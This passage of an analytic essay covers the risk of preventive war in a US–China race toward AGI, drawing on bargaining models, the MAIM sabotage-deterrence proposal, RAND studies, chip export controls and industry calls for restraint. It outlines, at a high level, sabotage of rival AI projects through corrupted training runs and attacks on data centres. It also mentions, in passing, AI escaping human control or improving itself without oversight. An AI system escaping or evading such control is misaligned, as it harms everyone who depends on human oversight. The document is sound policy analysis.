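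In his chapter "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, treats speed itself as the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. One crisis he expects is a war he calls preemptive, though it is really preventive because a state attacks to stop a rival from acquiring an intolerable capability. If the state feared that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, or to grow so much faster that the state could never catch up, Brundage thinks it might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information.

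The Cold War rivals had years to work out how deterrence would work between them and to build up military contacts, but Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage points out that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so fast that the fighting becomes serious before any leader understands it.

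Kreps and Brundage both want more transparency. Brundage suggests that governments track large concentrations of chips, notify each other before major releases and arrange visits to each other's laboratories, though he acknowledges that tracking chips would not be enough by itself. The collection's editors think the disagreement about speed depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. The stated purpose of Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment was to avoid helping other developers, which suggests that competition does make transparency less likely.

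### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025, which is meant to keep the peace through the threat of preventive action. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will disable the project, because a superintelligence could threaten their survival whether the state controls it or loses control of it. They expect that a state that understands this will not make the attempt.

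The threat covers a range of measures, starting with spying on what a rival is building. Hackers or insiders could then covertly corrupt a model's training so that it performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim might never be sure that anyone had interfered. If this failed, the attacker could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, and after that use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists by default, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one.

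MAIM resembles the visible build-up in Debs and Monteiro's theory, where the prospect of an attack deters the builder. Sabotage is a more believable threat than war because it harms the attacker less, but it also deters less. In the earlier example, a builder that loses a war ends up with 0.25. If sabotage only wrecks its project, it ends up with 0.35, which is its old share of 0.4 minus the 0.05 it spent. The rival would need at least a 90% chance of detecting and stopping the project to make the attempt unattractive, compared with 75% when the penalty is war. The required chance is higher still because the builder could try again.

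A declining state may also be tempted to act on weaker evidence when the measure would do it little harm. Suppose it loses 0.05 by attempting sabotage, including the risk that the conflict escalates, and the sabotage has an even chance of preventing the shift for good. Sabotage is then worthwhile once the probability of the shift passes 20%, half the threshold for war. In the collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller adds that the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. MAIM might therefore produce many small attacks, some on projects that would never have threatened anyone.

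In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates several other objections that he and fellow RAND researchers have made. He thinks the threat is not believable because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think an attacker would need to hit so many targets. It could disrupt the training of one model by hacking, or threaten something valuable unrelated to AI. This is a reasonable answer while the most dangerous work depends on a few projects, but it becomes weaker if millions of automated researchers can work from whatever data centres are still running.

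Mazarr also doubts that any government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, especially since there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections would help. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage can demand access to a rival's sites. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day report only whether a site is creating a destabilising model, without revealing any secrets, though the inspectors would still have to know what counts as destabilising.

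*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to setting a threshold with "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. But companies are approaching that point gradually, as AI does a growing share of their research, and no particular share marks the moment for a rival to attack. A rival that waited for full automation would probably be too late.

A third objection is that MAIM gives the leader a reason to hurry. If it builds superintelligence before its rivals strike, it may be able to use it to stop them from striking. Hendrycks and colleagues reply to a related idea, that a leader could protect its data centres by building them underground. They argue that this would take three to five times as long and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the sites during construction. Their reply doesn't cover a leader that speeds up its research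 in buildings it already has. If rivals had only a few months of warning, they might have to attack on suspicion or lose the chance.

Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the arrangement needs upkeep. They want governments to state in advance which actions would provoke which responses, place data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They see the standoff as a temporary measure to give states time to develop better verification methods.

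Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a response to the critics of MAIM. Patell and Guest quote its claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This is the commitment problem, and it explains why Hendrycks and Khoja rely on force instead of promises. But MAIM also depends on a promise, because a state will give up its bid for dominance only if it believes that its rivals will then leave its ordinary AI industry alone. Those rivals might welcome an excuse to damage it.

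Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing, concealing and protecting AI facilities. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one state dominate. If he is right, power will shift slowly enough for the two states to bargain over it, unless the steps add up to a very large change that both can foresee.

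Concealing and dispersing facilities, as he proposes, makes them harder to attack, which reduces the temptation to strike first, but it also makes them harder to monitor. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, hidden build-ups lead to war, and in the theory behind MAIM, a state that fortifies its data centres appears to be preparing a bid for dominance.

### Why a rival's doubts make reassurance easier

Patell and Guest approach the problem from the leader's side. In their model, an adversary compares the cost of a preventive war, c, with what it would lose if the United States used a decisive advantage to threaten its survival, V. If it thinks this will happen with probability p, it refrains from war only if

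p ≤ c/V.

The threshold of 0.4 in the running example follows the same rule. Compared with the best peaceful outcome without a shift, war lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.2 and the shift lowers it by 0.5, and 0.2 divided by 0.5 is 0.4.

The adversary's fear depends on three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States will get one, and that an American government will then use it aggressively. Suppose the adversary puts the first at 80%, the second at 70% if the first is true, and the third at 80% if both are. The product is 45%, just above the threshold. Without proving that it is harmless, the United States could still persuade the adversary to lower the third figure to 70%. The product would then fall to 39%, and war would no longer be worthwhile.

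Some gestures would not achieve even that. An expensive show of goodwill persuades nobody if an aggressive government would pay for it too, and an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding war before it becomes dominant. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that the United States would recover only if it kept its word. For example, it could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked another country, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to retake them by force, but it would then have to deal with the host and its original victim at once.

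They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and building weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Neither would be a guarantee with today's technology. Users can often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and an adversary would have to verify that the United States had no hidden models or weapons without such limits. But even without a guarantee, such measures can change the probability of preventive action by ten percentage points.

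Doubts about how long the advantage would last help in the same way. If the adversary expects to catch up within a few years, it needs to believe in American restraint only until then. Chips held abroad could provide that assurance for that long, even if they later became obsolete.

Transparency about capability can undo this advantage. If inspections convinced the adversary that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was certain to get one, the first two figures would rise to 100%. To prevent the same war, the United States would then have to lower the third from 80% to 40%, instead of only to 70%.

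## Whether governments would act on the incentive

A government might not attack even when a shift in power rules out every bargain. Its leaders might doubt the forecast, expect an attack to fail, or fear the resulting war more than the rival's rise. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

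### What would make an attack worthwhile

The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies a set of variables to three scenarios for preventive military action. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four main variables:

- the kind of power shift that the state expects
- how well different preventive measures would work
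- how much those measures would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, which includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger

The earlier calculations mostly left out the second variable because they assumed that a war would settle the matter permanently. In the running example, an overnight shift cuts the declining state's best peaceful outcome from 0.7 to 0.2, so preventing it forever is worth 0.5. Delaying it by three years is worth only 0.07 to a state with a discount factor of 0.95. A strike that cost 0.1 and was certain to succeed would still have to delay the shift by more than four years to be worthwhile.

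According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. The length of the lead matters because, by the same arithmetic, the declining state would lose only 0.07 by accepting a rival's advantage that disappeared after three years, provided the rival did not use those years to make it permanent.

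Clark concludes that the risk depends on whether national leaders come to expect AGI to transform the world. But leaders would need more than this expectation to attack. According to a passage Clark quotes, they might gamble on war if they think the shift will be irrevocable and leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. They must also think that force can prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which makes the low overall estimate plausible.

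### Keeping a monopoly

The bargaining model gives one reason why a state might fight harder to keep an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.15 by fighting. If only one has AGI, its chance of winning is 0.9 and it would lose 0.05 by fighting, while the other state would rather give up everything than fight. Both states are very patient, and any shift in power happens overnight.

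| | State that fears a rival's monopoly | State that fears losing its own |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war today | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Best peaceful outcome if the shift happens | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Best peaceful outcome if it does not | 0.65 | 1 |
| Probability of the shift above which no bargain exists | 60% | 43% |

If both shifts were certain, the incentive would be equally strong, because war would be better than the best peaceful outcome by 0.2 in each case. The state with the monopoly has a lower threshold because it would lose less by fighting over a shift that might never come. It would probably also have better evidence, because it would know what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on forecasts.

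The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet programme, which is a reason for caution about assuming that governments would act on the incentive. A state with a monopoly on a new weapon may still lose a lot by fighting. If the AGI monopolist's loss from fighting were 0.15 instead of 0.05, its threshold would rise from 43% to 71%. A rival with nuclear weapons could make the loss much higher.

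### Why beliefs matter more than the technology

Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the AI race can cause a war only if AI gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. He thinks whether deterrence fails depends less on the pace of progress and the real effects of AGI than on what leaders believe about them. This makes takeoff speed a less direct cause of war than the bargaining model suggests, although a run of striking results could change several governments' beliefs at once.

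RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish and English notice of another RAND paper, says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that even a perfect intelligence would find it hard to win easily, because opposing armed forces adapt. If policymakers agree, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely.

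Mueller gives several reasons why China might not want to attack even if it expected the United States to reach AGI first. China might plan to copy American advances and put them to better use, and so prefer espionage to sabotage. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The first reason is somewhat more plausible because some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, so an attack that stopped American progress would also remove a source of Chinese progress.

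He is less worried than many writers partly because he expects a slow shift. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher before the 2030s, although such a system might not meet his definition of AGI.

### How a state could discourage an attack

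Mueller groups the ways to discourage a preventive attack into protection, threats and reassurance. Protection includes hiding or hardening data centres and spreading the work over more sites. A government pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever weak point remains. Protection also works badly against very cheap attacks, such as a hacking attempt that costs almost nothing, because a rival has little reason not to try even if the chance of success is small.

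Threats of retaliation deter large attacks best. A missile campaign big enough to cripple the American AI industry would risk nuclear war, but a small or ambiguous act of sabotage probably would not. Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI facilities in return might not deter sabotage either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to both programmes if its rival lost more.

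Reassurance matters because leaders compare an attack with what they expect from peace. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. But reassurance can conflict with protection, because a country that leaves its data centres exposed to prove its good intentions also makes them easier to attack.

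He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily if its rival is already nervous. The American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies and their supporters get more attention and attract investment by promising dramatic results. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become helps leaders prepare, but it may also give them the beliefs that make an attack attractive.

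*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way to prepare that depends less on forecasts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. This strategy makes most sense if nobody can tell how large the shift will be. But if one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage within months, resilient data centres would not protect its rivals for long.

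### Evidence from attacks on nuclear programmes

Past nuclear programmes offer a partial test, since a state that acquires nuclear weapons can become much harder to defeat or coerce. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) compiles cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and tests statistically which conditions made this more likely.

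Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or plan to attack, if they had already fought the state building the weapons, if the two states' foreign policies diverged, or if the state building the weapons was highly autocratic. They found little evidence that the prospect of military retaliation deterred attackers. Their results fit the fourth variable in the RAND study, because a state that expects conflict with its rival has more to fear from the rival's growth.

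This is weaker evidence about a contest between the United States and China, because both already have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike a country still working on its first bomb. The test also compares how threatening different states looked, and does not measure whether a larger or faster expected shift makes an attack more likely.

### What players do in simulated races

In simulations, observers can watch people respond to a takeoff that has not happened. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, set during an international crisis on the way to transformative AI. Players discussed the crisis with a simulated national security adviser and recommended a response to the president. Those who thought the first country to develop transformative AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

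Another exercise suggests that a measure meant to avoid fighting might provoke it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

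The moderator raised the risk to Taiwan, so the increase is evidence of what the game's organisers consider plausible, not of what China would do. The players' choices are more informative, but six runs are a small sample, and the players were not risking a real war. They may also act more boldly than real governments would, because an exercise presents them with a crisis and requires a decision.

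Mathematical models of the race predict worse outcomes when states interact only once. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the stable outcome of a one-time game. Cooperation to limit AI's spread becomes possible if AI also creates dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the decision to accelerate AI development.

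Such models show which beliefs are enough to produce conflict, but not whether governments hold them. They also treat the contest as a one-time game, in which players cannot build trust or retaliate later. The United States and China can expect to deal with each other for decades, unless one of them foresees a decisive advantage that would end the contest. A belief in a sudden takeoff can therefore make the one-time model more realistic.

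### Export controls

American restrictions on chip exports are the clearest case so far of a government trying to slow a rival's AI development. Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the controls aim to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, and warns that they could lead to conflict. The controls are preventive action in the broad sense used here, though they fall far short of an attack.

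American chip controls suggest that the United States is racing, because it is using them to preserve a lead instead of negotiating over how large that lead should be. They do not prove that American officials expect a sudden takeoff. A government might restrict chips because it fears better Chinese weapons in ten years, or because it wants its own companies to stay ahead.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that his administration would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* attributes much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how near superintelligence is. Even a short delay could be valuable if it is near, but otherwise strict controls may mainly cost American suppliers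 sales in the world's largest chip market.

Brookings defended the decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. The results of 2026 have disproved that, so the same reasoning now supports tighter controls. The decision suggests that the administration either did not expect a large, sudden shift soon or thought the sales were worth the risk.

China has so far worked around the controls instead of using force, which is some evidence that a state will try evasion first when a rival holds it back.

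### Planning for attack while talking about safety

American policy experts have begun to discuss force openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urges the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at CNAS, went further at an online event. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted by Ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said that agencies including the Department of Defense should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, among them espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

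These proposals come from a research centre, and the government has not adopted them. CNAS doubts that AGI would bring sudden dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, but its report recommends preparing for an attack in case a sudden shift does occur. It also recommends talks with China and a plan to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China develops it first.

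In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a government will treat data centres as military targets once fighting has begun, but starting a war to slow a rival's AI is a much bigger step.

CNAS finds no single Chinese policy towards AGI. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. If Chinese leaders give less weight to AGI than American companies do, they have less reason to fear that an American company will build it.

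The two governments have also started to bargain, at least over safety. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In November they spoke of joint guardrails. Neither step limits either country's computing power or how fast its companies may advance, so neither yet reduces a possible power shift.

Also in November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That is a much more serious view of sudden change than one would expect from a government interested only in practical uses of AI. But the danger it described was AI escaping human control, which would threaten China and the United States alike. The essay would be much stronger evidence of a motive to attack if it had warned that America would use superintelligence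 to dominate China.

An article from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that no country can manage the most serious AI risks alone. It calls for putting AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks between China and the United States. This suggests that governments may bargain, but they could still race, because the article acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind.

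National security officials seem far from agreeing on what AI will do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior leaders for an OpenAI paper and found deep uncertainty about the technology, which left room for incompatible views of future security. That uncertainty probably reduces the risk of a deliberate attack today.

### Companies that want to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to pace the frontier, meaning to deliberately slow the improvement of the most powerful models. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. They were concerned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight.

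This is the strongest public sign that people close to the technology expect rapid change. They proposed restraint, but Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that its competitors will too. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown.

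The United States could make such a deal binding on American companies by law, an advantage that governments lack, but it could not bind Chinese companies. If Chinese models were seven months behind and kept improving at the old pace while American progress slowed to half speed, the American lead would disappear in 14 months. It would last longer if Chinese progress depended on American models and slowed as well.

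In his essay, Amodei still supports racing China. Bauschard, who doubts that a lead in models would bring dominance, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Amodei's essay thus points to bargaining among American companies while the two countries keep racing. That combination gives Chinese leaders a reason to worry if they believe the essay's account of what AI may soon do.

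### A strategy for keeping every option open

In the same month, RAND published "Freedom of Action", a broader strategy for the United States. Its central idea, as Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, is that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how AI will develop. The spending would cover research on AI safety, better monitoring of AI at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, reform of national security agencies, and emergency plans.

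The strategy compares seven approaches, which differ greatly in how they treat a rival.

| Approach | What the United States would do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts | The United States can gain and keep a decisive advantage |
| Co-Development | Build superintelligence with others, including China, under shared control | Countries can cooperate, and people can live safely with the result |
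| Preparedness | Coordinate informally and prepare society for AI accidents | People can live safely with advanced AI |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set limits | Countries can restrain themselves and check on each other |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes | Force or technology controls can stop rivals |
| Continuity of Society | Build protected settlements so that some people survive | Every other approach has failed |
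| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe | Holding AI back is more dangerous than developing it |

Dominance involves both racing and suppressing rivals, and Deterrence could require preventive attacks. Co-Development and Moratorium depend on bargaining. A government could switch strategies as its beliefs changed. For example, evidence that a decisive advantage was possible would favour Dominance, while a reliable way to verify restraint would favour a Moratorium.

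RAND recommends paying for protection against a large, sudden shift, though it does not assume one will happen. Clark thinks actual American policy is closest to Acceleration, with too little spent on safety. Moving to Freedom of Action would give the government better ways to verify an agreement and better information about which foreign facilities to attack. The Chinese government might find it hard to tell which purpose the United States had in mind.
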